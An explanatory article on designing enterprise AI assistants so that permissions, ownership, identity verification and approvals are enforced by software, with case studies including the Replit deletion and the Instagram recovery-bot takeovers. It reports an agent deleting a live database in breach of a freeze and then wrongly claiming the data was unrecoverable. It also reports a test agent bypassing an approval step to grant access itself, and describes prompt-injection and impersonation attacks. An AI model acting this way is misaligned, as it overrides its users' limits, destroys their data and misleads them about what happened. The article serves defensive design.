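# Which decisions an enterprise AI assistant should not make: permissions, ownership checks, retry limits and approvals

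## How an assistant acts, and where a decision can be made

An enterprise AI assistant is a language model that a company has connected to its own software. Besides answering questions, it can look up a customer's orders, refund a card payment, cancel a flight or give an employee access to a folder. Engineers also call such a system an agent. The functions available to the assistant are its tools. To use one, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as refund(order, amount).

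Companies like this arrangement because the model can handle requests that nobody planned for. A customer can write three rambling paragraphs about a broken appliance, and the model will usually work out what they want. But the model is also flexible on questions where a company wants no flexibility, such as whether the customer has proved who they are. The model has discretion when the outcome depends on how it reads the text it is given. The alternative is a fixed check, which ordinary software runs and which gives the same answer for the same facts, whatever the model writes. Much of the work of designing these assistants is choosing between discretion and a fixed check for each question.

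### One refund

Suppose a customer writes in a shop's website chat that their coffee grinder arrived cracked, and asks for the $120 back on order 8812.

The shop's software assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that the model will read. It contains the company's instructions and refund policy, a description of each tool, and the conversation so far. The model can only respond by producing more text. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop with an assistant of this kind, whose instructions allow it to either message the customer or call a tool at each turn, but not both. For the grinder, the model will probably call a lookup tool first. The order record is then added to the prompt as text, and the model writes refund(order=8812, amount=120).

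The proposed call is a line of text, and no money moves until the shop's software acts on it. In a careful design, the call goes to a gate, which is software between the model and its tools that allows or refuses each call. If the gate allows it, the tool's code runs. This code is an ordinary program that may check a few conditions before it sends an instruction to the systems that hold the data, here the order database and the payment processor. Those systems record the refund, the result returns to the model as text, and the model tells the customer.

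The customer asked for one thing, but quite a few questions need answers before the money goes out. Some of them are questions of fact or authority, and the answers lie in records:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Is the customer verified? | The verification status: the system's record of whether, and how strongly, this person has proved their identity in this session |
| Is order 8812 theirs? | The owner recorded on the order, compared with the logged-in account |
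| Is $120 within the limit? | The order total, any earlier refunds, and the ceiling for this tool |
| Is an approval in force, if the refund needs one? | The approval record: who gave it, for which order and amount, until when |
| May the card number be shown? | The rule for that field and that reader |
| Has the refund already been sent? | The payment ledger |

Other questions require interpretation. The assistant has to work out which order the customer means, if they have two and may have mistyped the number, and whether the grinder cracked in transit or the shop sent the wrong model. It also has to decide how to word the answer for somebody who is already annoyed. The database doesn't contain these answers, so the assistant has to get them by reading what the customer wrote, which language models do well.

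This division is imperfect because the model's answer to "which order?" becomes an argument in the tool call, and the fixed checks run on that argument. If the model picks the wrong one of the customer's own two orders, the ownership check passes and the wrong refund goes out. In *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) examined 36 retail conversations in which a GPT-4o agent had failed. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information; in 25%, it had misjudged what the shop's rules required. GPT-4o is old now, but the point about the kinds of error still holds. Checks on ownership and amount limit the damage a misreading can do, but they do not correct the misreading.

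### Four places to settle a question

The shop needs to check whether order 8812 belongs to the customer. It can do this in the prompt, the gate, the tool's code, or the system that holds the orders.

The prompt is the easiest place to put a decision, since it takes only a sentence. For example, the retail policy in τ²-bench limits the agent to helping one user per conversation and requires it to deny requests that concern anyone else. Such instructions do have an effect. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

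A rule in a prompt influences the model but does not bind it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which includes both the company's rule and the customer's message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that a model has no inner distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". The rule makes compliant output more probable, but the model can still produce other output. Odd phrasing also shifts the probabilities, as does a customer's insistence that a supervisor has already agreed.

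*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that can avoid the problem by relying on facts in real tool results and the customer's own messages, never on the model's claims. It allows or blocks a call within microseconds. Without the gate, the tested agent broke the written policy in most of its data-changing calls on airline tasks. If the model writes that the customer is verified, the gate's decision doesn't change until a tool result confirms it. The gate guarantees that no call that goes through it breaks the rule as written, given the facts it has. The guarantee doesn't cover calls that reach the tool by another route, and if someone mistypes a limit, the gate enforces the mistyped limit.

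Some software called a gate offers less protection than this. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, describe an advisory version that intercepts the first unauthorised data-changing call after each customer message, sends the agent a correction, and then lets calls through until the customer writes again. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that ignores the correction and repeats the call will succeed. This is a sensible way to help a cooperative agent through a long procedure, which is what they built it for, but it is not an adequate way to protect somebody else's order. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the same distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that mechanisms against mistakes that a person can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection".

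The tool's code is the next place, and Yao and colleagues print a good specimen, the tool that exchanges items in a delivered order. It tests a lot:

- the order exists, and its status is "delivered";
- the items to be exchanged are in the order;
- each replacement is the same type of product and is in stock;
- the payment method is on file for the order's owner, and a gift card has enough on it to cover any difference in price.

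The code enforces the policy's rule that an order can be exchanged only once, because the first exchange changes the order's status and a second call then fails the status test. But the tool takes only an order number, two lists of items and a payment method, with no input for who is asking. The code looks up the order's owner to check the payment method but never compares that owner with the person in the chat, so that comparison is left to the prompt.

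Yao and colleagues did this deliberately. They wanted to test whether agents follow rules, so they put some restrictions in code and left others to the model. The airline policy in τ²-bench includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met" (an API is the set of functions that a system offers to other programs). A real shop has no such reason to leave restrictions to the model. Adding a customer number to the tool's inputs for the model to fill in would not help, because the model would then be supplying the evidence for a check on its own conduct. The shop's software has to take the number from the login session and attach it after the model has finished writing.

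The last place a decision can be made is the system that holds the data. A rule there has the widest reach because it applies to every caller, including the assistant, the website, employees using an admin screen, and scripts. If the payment processor rejects any refund larger than what the customer paid, no prompt or bug in the gate can change that. But the processor and the database can check only the information they receive. Tools often log in to a database under a single account of their own, with rights over every order. The database then receives a valid request from the refund tool, but nothing in the request identifies the customer in the chat.

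### The confused deputy

This is known as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

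The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and used its right on the customer's behalf. Hardy writes that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the customer's, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the compiler got its licence.

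The refund tool can go wrong in the same way. A tool that refunds any order by number is fine while only trained staff use it. If it is connected to a customer chat, a stranger who types 8812 can use the shop's authority to refund an order that isn't theirs. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, a customer would give the compiler a ticket for one of their own files. They couldn't make it write to the billing file because they would have no ticket for that file.

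Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. For the shop, this means checking that the customer owns the order when the refund call arrives, not just once when the chat begins. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

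Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Tymshare's compiler needed to write only its statistics file but had permission to write to a whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records. But a customer could still have named the statistics file instead, and Hardy notes that it needs protection too. Least privilege therefore limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not fix the confusion. For example, a tool that can only issue refunds can still refund the wrong person's order.

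When the deputy is a language model, it is also open to prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The text may come straight from the user, or it may be in an email, a web page or a delivery note that the assistant opens. The name echoes SQL injection, in which a website treats a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a fix of that kind, because the model treats everything as text to continue. It suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, a phrase quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. If that is right, it is sensible to work out what a confused model could do and limit it.

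### Measuring how often an agent gets it right

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from τ²-bench, a test in which one language model acts as a company's agent and another plays a customer, working from a short script. In one script, the customer wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If that isn't possible, the customer will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Otherwise, the customer wants to leave the order unchanged. The agent has the company's policy in its prompt and tools that read and change a simulated database. The test has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

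Scoring is based mainly on the end result. For retail and airline tasks, software compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks whether the agent gave the customer the information they needed. This is quick and objective, but it misses some breaches of procedure. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could return an item without the customer's explicit "yes", which the policy forbids, and still score a success. Barres and colleagues had people review 200 conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors serious enough to make the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones. Some recorded agent failures are therefore caused by the simulated customer, and a difference of a few points between two agents may mean little.

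Yao and colleagues also introduced the measure pass^k: the chance that an agent completes a task correctly in all of k repeated attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Three successes in four trials give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, and a pass^4 of zero.

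*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, as θ^k when the attempts are independent and each has the same probability θ of success. An agent that is right 90% of the time therefore has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being right four times in a row, and about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being right eight times in a row.

Real agents usually do better than this arithmetic suggests from their average score, because tasks differ in difficulty. In Kang and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.4 without any guard had a pass^1 of 80% on retail tasks. At that rate, four independent attempts would all succeed 41% of the time, but the measured pass^4 was 59.6%. On airline tasks, the average was 64%, which predicts a pass^4 of 17%, and the measured figure was 46%. The agent gets some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. This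 helps a company somewhat, because steady failures are easier to find in testing than occasional ones.

The gap is still large. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate real software products through tools, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of single attempts. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 58.8% all three times.

Repetition can also work against the company on questions of authority, because a person who wants a refund on somebody else's order needs only one success. If a rule in the prompt holds 99% of the time and attempts are independent, somebody who tries a hundred times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This number is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and an attacker learns from the refusals. A check that compares the order's recorded owner with the logged-in account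 gives the same result every time, provided that it is written correctly and every refund call goes through it.

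## Permissions: a deleted database and an assistant that files access requests

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the contents of a live database during a freeze, when its user had forbidden all changes. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, so the surrounding software accepted the command as it would have on any other day.

The user was Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. He was trying out Replit, a service that builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions, and posting about it as he went. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the live one behind the finished application, and wrote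 that this "should never be possible".

### Instructions and access at Replit

Lemkin had instructed the agent, in a file of standing instructions, to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which relies on screenshots that he posted. He had also declared a "code and action freeze". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) links them to a different problem, the agent's habit of inventing data, so it is unclear how many of them concerned the freeze.

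The screenshots also identify the command, npm run db:push. It changes a database's structure to match the application's code, and it can destroy data in the process. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live service. The agent needed a database to build the app, and the only one available held the live records. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides that uses the incident as its opening example, sums it up well: "the freeze was words; the credentials were real". (A credential is whatever a program presents to prove what it may do, such as a password or a key.)

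Why the agent ran the command is less clear. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" on finding the database empty, and several headlines repeated the word. But a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one, whether or not it matches what happened. The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data, though Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad attributed the agent's action to its lack of access to the right internal documentation.

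Lemkin's account is also open to doubt. The Stack points out that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and considers "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project. Lemkin called it a demo app, though the data in it was real. Perhaps his instructions were less clear than he remembers, but the agent would have had the same credential even if they had been clearer.

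Replit's main remedy was to take that credential away. Its documentation now describes two databases for every app. The agent can edit the development database and can usually read live data through a read-only copy, but it cannot modify the production database. Structural changes reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and applies them after the user approves. Users can still lose a column's data if they rename the column and don't confirm the rename when Replit asks.

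Masad also promised a planning mode that lets the user discuss the project without the agent changing anything. SaaStr doubts that this is an enforceable freeze, since the agent can still edit code whenever the user is in the ordinary mode. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and The Register reports that the agent broke his latest freeze seconds later. If the test and live databases are separate, an agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the code and the test data, but it can't reach the live records.

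### A request for a dashboard

Replit could take write access away from its agent because building an app seldom requires changing live data. This is harder for an assistant that helps employees get access, because its task is to change somebody's permissions.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who has built several enterprise AI products, describes his team's test of an agent that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and called the permission endpoint, the address where the application accepts changes to who can see what. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to do this. Vuppala doesn't say whether the call succeeded.

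He explains his redesign through a hypothetical employee, Emily, who has a customer review tomorrow and asks for view access to the "Acme usage dashboard". Each step in the redesign removes a particular way for the agent to exceed its job. This is one practitioner's account, and he reports no measured results.

The assistant is easy to build with a shared administrator account, and it works well in a demonstration. In real use, however, a deadline, a persuasive user or an instruction hidden in a document can lead it to change real permissions. The log then shows the name of the service account, but not who wanted the access or who approved it.

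In the redesign, Emily's identity comes from her signed-in session, and a trusted link connects it to her account in the analytics application. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue limited to items that Emily is allowed to know about. If two dashboards match, it asks her which one she means. From then on, the software uses the dashboard's system identifier, which stays the same even if somebody changes the display name.

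A policy check then confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request viewing access, and the agent shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow (the software that handles access requests) records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. The request system compares the submission with the record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost, a retry returns the same number. A different dashboard or higher access requires a new confirmation.

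Emily's confirmation also lets her catch a misreading, which the fixed checks on a refund could not do. If she reads the screen, she can see whether the agent has picked the wrong Acme dashboard. But the confirmation is useless if the agent can click the button itself. Vuppala thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey, a login key that stays on the person's device.

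While the request is pending, Emily adds that the owner is out and asks the agent to just give her access. This is the situation from the original test, and the agent may well try the same thing again. It now lacks the credential to succeed, because the design divides the work among separate components:

| Component | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The assistant | Submit the request that Emily confirmed, and check who can open a dashboard |
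| The access workflow | Keep the record of the request and of the approver's decision |
| The provisioning service | Change access, but only with an approval in the workflow record |
| The analytics application | Accept a change from the provisioning service and refuse one from the assistant |

The assistant never sees the provisioning service's credential. The application refuses the assistant's attempt whether the cause was Emily's deadline, a malicious document or the model's own reasoning, and records the refusal in a log that the assistant can't edit. The assistant then tells Emily that her request is waiting for approval. If company policy names a backup approver, the assistant offers to send the request to them.

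Once the designated approver agrees, the provisioning service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record and takes nothing from the agent's messages. The service has privileges of its own, so it could also become a confused deputy. If it acted on a message from the agent that the approver had agreed, moving the credential out of the agent's reach would have achieved very little. For the same reason, the agent must have no way to write an approval into the record. The service also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has left the Acme account since asking, the workflow pauses for a review.

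Even after the grant, a missing licence or an account restriction may stop Emily from opening the dashboard. The agent checks in the application what Emily's own account can do, because opening the dashboard with a service account would prove only that the service account can open it. If Emily has access, the agent sends her the link. Otherwise, it tells her either that the approval came through but viewing is blocked, or that it could not check. It then passes the problem to the access team with the request number.

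Vuppala proposes testing all this by running Emily's request three times, first along the normal path, then with a direct attempt to grant access, and then with a lost reply. The second run would reproduce his original incident. It passes if the application refuses the change and Emily's permissions are unchanged. He gives no results, but any company with a test system could run these tests. The second doesn't depend on how often a particular model tries to grant access directly.

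### What OAuth tokens record

The application can treat the assistant differently from an administrator only if it can tell them apart. Many companies use a family of standards called OAuth for this. A server issues digital passes, called tokens, which a program presents with its requests. Two of the OAuth standards cover most of what Emily's request needs.

The first, OAuth Token Exchange, lets a program trade one token for another. Emily's assistant could use it to obtain a token that identifies both her and the assistant, so that the application can distinguish the assistant's calls from Emily's own. According to Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, the token's "act" field identifies the current actor, and fields nested inside it can preserve earlier actors when one agent hands work to another. The new token can also be narrower than the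 old one, for example valid for only one service or resource.

The second standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for one action on one resource, such as viewing the Acme dashboard. A traditional permission can be as broad as "read and manage dashboards".

The company has to decide what Emily may delegate, because neither standard specifies this. The server that issues tokens then applies the company's policy. If the policy allows the assistant to change permissions for anyone who asks, Emily can get a valid token that identifies her, the assistant and the exact permission to be changed. The token would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not stop the change. The application also has to read the details in the token and act on them, since they have no effect if it checks only whether the token is genuine.

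### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare's proposal extends the same approach from a single request to a task with many steps. The software must authorise every action separately, taking into account which agent is acting, which task it has, and which sensitive resources the task has already touched. Silverlock sets out five principles:

- Each credential belongs to one task, expires with it, and is useless to someone who steals the token alone.
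- Enforcement takes place in the network and in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls.
- People approve only the decisions that deserve their attention.
- Policy owners review permissions against records of past runs, and any change applies to future tasks.
- During a task, permissions can shrink but never grow.

The first principle addresses a weakness of ordinary service accounts, whose keys may remain valid for months. A ten-minute task can leave such a key in a log, where somebody else can find it. Silverlock proposes a credential that records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, and that works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives. An existing standard called DPoP links a token to a key in this way, but its proof covers only the request's address and type, not its contents. For a refund tool, the proof might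 not cover the amount. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request, check it, and send it unchanged.

The permissions for a task come from a template that someone approves in advance. When the task starts, the software calculates a capability ceiling, the most that the agent can do during the task. If T is the set of actions in the template, P the set that the person behind the task may perform, and A the set that the agent service may perform, the ceiling is at most

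$$C = T \cap P \cap A.$$

An action is in C only if it is in all three sets. If the template covers three tables but the employee who starts the task can read only two of them, the agent can read at most those two. Policies set by the company or the resource's owner may restrict it further.

Hardy's compiler worked with the union of its own authority and its customer's. Under this rule, which allows only the intersection, no customer could have used it to overwrite the billing records, but it also couldn't have recorded its usage statistics, because customers had no right to write to that file. Some legitimate jobs, such as granting Emily access, need authority that the user lacks. This is a good reason to put the power to grant access in a separate provisioning service that acts only when an approver has agreed.

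The fifth principle covers actions that are harmless at the start of a task but dangerous later, a problem that Emily's example doesn't raise. Silverlock describes a finance agent that collects a settlement report from a payment processor each night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It can also open a support case with the processor. Because the report is confidential, the agent loses access to the processor and the support tool before the harness releases the report to it. One of the ledgers contains a prompt injection, an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, but the harness blocks the attempt. The network would also block a direct connection to the processor. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some totals, because free text could leak account details.

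Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. An assistant that reads confidential files and sends messages in the same task needs such a mechanism. The fixed request in Vuppala's design has no equivalent, and a single access request probably doesn't need one.

The two designs also put their checks in different places. Vuppala relies most on the application that holds the permission, which can refuse the assistant's call whatever route the call takes. Silverlock relies on the harness and the network, which can track what the agent has already read, information the application usually lacks. But the harness offers no protection against a call that bypasses it, as Silverlock acknowledges. A company with the means should use both.

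Silverlock and Vuppala also differ on human approval, though less than it first appears. Silverlock warns that people who see constant prompts start clicking without reading, and gives Windows User Account Control as an example. He wants people to approve templates and occasional high-risk actions. In Vuppala's design, Emily confirms every request and an approver then decides. This is reasonable for a few requests a week about dashboards that both of them know, but Silverlock's objection would fully apply if the assistant filed forty a day.

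Silverlock doesn't report a trial of the Agent Access Model, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the model would require. He acknowledges a large gap in the model, which assumes that each task runs under a single authority that the software fixes at the start. An assistant in a shared channel may serve one employee who can see revenue figures and another who can't, and he knows of no widely used system that handles this from end to end.

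### Tasks that a narrow assistant loses

Limiting an assistant's permissions also prevents it from doing some useful things. If the dashboard's owner is away and company policy names no backup approver, Emily goes into her customer review without figures that an assistant with an administrator account would have got for her in seconds.

Replit's users noticed a similar loss after the company separated the databases. In a forum thread called *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it "a little annoying" during very active development. Another user, in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, wanted to turn a plain text field in the live database into one that accepts only certain values, but could find no way to change the field and the existing data together, in step with the new code.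 Replit's current publishing process does carry structural changes to the live database, but according to its documentation, a change of type can fail if existing values don't convert. The agent can't fix those values in production, so the user has to edit them by hand or find another way.

The finance agent also loses a useful tool. Suppose the settlement report contains a real error by the processor. The agent had a support tool for such cases, but it lost access when it read the report. Someone now has to authorise a new task to report the error. Because the details come from a confidential report, the new task starts under the same restrictions unless an authorised step clears those details for release. This is slow, and on most nights it wouldn't protect the company from anything.

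These are complaints from individual users and consequences of a design on paper. Neither Vuppala nor Silverlock measured how much work a narrow assistant loses, which probably varies a lot by task. UT Austin's slides suggest varying the controls with the possible harm. Under that scheme, an agent can read files and make reversible local edits automatically, but it needs a person to approve the exact action before it sends an email or publishes a grade, and it needs two people or an emergency procedure to delete data. Much of a coding agent's daily work would then continue without interruption.

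The loss matters for safety as well as convenience, because people who can't get their work done look for a way around the check. One reply in the first forum thread suggests connecting the live app to the development database, using its address and password. This would solve the user's problem but put the live records back where the agent can edit them, as they were before Lemkin's incident. A company that narrows an assistant's permissions therefore needs a legitimate way to ask for more.

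A single urgent request can go to someone else with the authority to approve it, most simply Emily's backup approver. According to UT Austin's slides, an operator's absence must never count as permission, and an emergency route should have stronger identity checks, logging and a review afterwards. If the task has to change, the Agent Access Model requires a new task with its own authorisation, so that nobody can talk the current agent into a wider role halfway through.

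When the same need keeps recurring, the template should change. SaaStr recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and earn more by proving reliable. This is sensible, but a good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it meets a prompt injection. Silverlock instead bases changes on what the task requires. It proposes a change to a policy owner if the software keeps refusing the same action, the refusals coincide with failed work, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support wider access. Refusals alone don't justify wider access, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Silverlock also proposes removing permissions that many successful runs never used, although the policy owner may keep one needed for a rare recovery.

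## Verification status: the Instagram account takeovers of 2026

Every check on Emily's permissions depends on the person in the session being Emily. If it is somebody else, the software will give that person whatever access Emily is allowed. Verifying identity is even harder for an assistant that helps people recover their accounts, because its users have lost the password that would normally prove who they are.

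In spring 2026, Instagram's assistant for locked-out users, High Touch Support, sent password reset links to people who did not own the accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes this to a bug. Users could ask the assistant for a reset link by email. The software should have compared the address the user gave with the one on file for the account, and rejected the request if they differed. Because of the bug, it sent the link to the address the user gave, even though it didn't match.

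Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, which suggests that the fault could be exploited for about six weeks. The period may have been longer, because The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a security blog's claim that the method appeared on Telegram in late March.

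The Maine entry lists 20,225 affected people. Meta counted users whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. In the Nebraska letter, about 37 of these users, Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the total, which seems right because Meta probably used the same method in every state. But the figure is an upper bound only on accounts that an unauthorised person entered. It leaves out people with two-factor authentication, whose passwords may have been changed even though no stranger got in.

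Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The Decoder's report that the attackers bypassed it entirely is probably wrong. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers who publicised the method said it failed on accounts with a second factor, and they had no reason to understate what they could do. The second factor worked because the login system checked it separately and did not rely on the recovery tool to have identified the right person.

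Meta switched off the tool on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It put every potentially affected account behind a checkpoint that required authentication, and told the users to reset their passwords through verified channels. Before relaunching the tool, it promised to fix the address check and to review similar recovery procedures across its platforms.

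### Was the chatbot persuaded?

Much of the press attributed the takeovers to a chatbot that was easily fooled. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that the bot complied without verifying who was asking. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared such bots to human support staff, who are also eager to help and can be tricked. The Decoder called the incident essentially a prompt injection.

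Meta, however, told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path", which did not properly compare the addresses.

If press reports are correct, Meta let a language model decide who owned an account, and strangers persuaded it that accounts were theirs. A more suspicious model would have refused more of them, but a persistent attacker needs to succeed only once. The sensible remedy is to have software compare the addresses instead of letting the model decide.

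According to Meta, the company had already assigned this check to software, and the software failed to perform it, so nobody needed to persuade the model of anything. In one respect, this failure was worse than a model's lapse of judgement, because a model that can be persuaded will still refuse some of the time, while a missing comparison lets everyone through. Moving a check into software therefore helps only if the check exists, is correct, and covers every route to the action. An engineer who reads "verify that the address matches" in a design document learns what the company wanted but cannot tell from it what the running code does.

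The two accounts are probably compatible. The hackers' videos can't show which one is right, because a chatbot that passes on a request with no check behind it produces the same conversation as one that has been persuaded. Even The Decoder, which blames the model, adds that the route the AI could call lacked a hard check. Meta has an interest in describing the failure as an ordinary bug, but it also has the logs that could show what happened. Meta's letter doesn't specify how much the model was supposed to decide, and "functioned as intended" is a weak defence if Meta intended the system to accept any address.

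Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, offers a third reading. He thinks the incident hardly counts as prompt injection and that the mistake was connecting a support bot to something that could hand over an account in a single step. His reading is consistent with either of the other explanations, and avoiding such connections is good advice whichever one is true.

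The explanations differ in what testing would have helped. If the fault was a missing comparison, a single automated test could have found it by requesting a reset for a test account, giving an address not on file, and checking that no link was sent. That test should run on every recovery route and after every release. If the fault was the model's judgement, testers would have had to try many phrasings and would still have covered only a sample of the possible ones. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* reports that when Meta launched its support assistant in March, it said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems to protect against bias and ensure consistency and accuracy. A model could do very well on such tests even if the code behind it sent reset links to addresses not on file.

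A rule that accepts only the email address on file shuts out people who have lost that email account along with their password. They need some other proof that existed before they asked for help. The Decoder suggests a notification to a device that the company has already verified. People who have lost that device too will need a slower procedure, however convincing their story sounds in the chat.

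### An email address as proof of identity

A flaw in ServiceNow is another example of the same problem. Large companies use ServiceNow's software for internal requests, such as ordering equipment or filing a support ticket, and employees can make these requests through a chat assistant on another platform. The software must then match the person in the chat to an employee account.

AppOmni, a security company, found that anyone who gave an employee's email address to ServiceNow's AI Platform could act as that employee, without the company's normal login or a second factor. ServiceNow confirms that this impersonation was possible in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), which lists it as CVE-2025-12420, and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. On 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow fixed most of the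 systems it hosts. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

An email address identifies an employee but does not prove that the employee is the one typing, since colleagues, suppliers and anyone with the employee's business card also know it. Meta's software failed to compare two addresses, whereas ServiceNow's software correctly matched the address to an employee but did not establish who was typing. The permission checks that followed did not help, because they applied the rights of the employee the stranger claimed to be.

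AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, since a stranger could do little more than send messages in someone else's name. It became critical because the stranger could also start AI agents from the same conversation, and one of them could create records almost anywhere in the system, including new administrator accounts. Similarly, code in Tymshare's compiler was harmless until the compiler received a new privilege. A company that gives an assistant a more powerful tool should therefore recheck whether the existing proof of identity is strong enough. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when an outside identity is linked to an account, approving agents before they go live, and removing unused ones.

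### Storing the verification status

Both failures suggest keeping verification status in a record that the model can read but not write. For the customer with the cracked coffee grinder, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session and account | Chat 5531, customer 207 | Limits the proof to one person in one conversation |
| Method | Code sent to the phone on file | Shows an investigator what evidence the shop accepted |
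| Strength | Level 2 | Lets the gate compare the proof with what the action requires |
| Expiry | 14:20 | Stops an old proof from covering a new request |

Only the authentication service, the software that checks passwords and codes, writes to this record. The model can trigger the service to send a code. The customer then types the code into a form that submits it directly to the service, which checks it and records the result. If the record is missing or expired, the gate treats the customer as unverified.

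The strength field is needed because some proofs are stronger than others. The shop might use level 1 for a customer who knows an order number and a postal code, level 2 for one who controls a phone or email address that was on file before the chat began, and level 3 for one with a passkey. These levels are only examples, and each company has to decide what its own actions require. Level 1 may be enough to give a delivery date. A refund to the original card needs little more, since a stranger gains almost nothing from it, but a refund to a new gift card is more attractive to a thief. Changing the email address on the account should require the strongest proof, because the shop will use the new address to verify the next request.

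The expiry matters because a customer can walk away from a shared computer or lose a phone. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about reusing earlier results, so the gate should read the record again at each tool call. The shop can let a proof of knowledge last for the whole chat and still ask for a new code before a sensitive change. The service should cancel the proof early if something relevant changes, for example if the account's owner reports a stolen phone.

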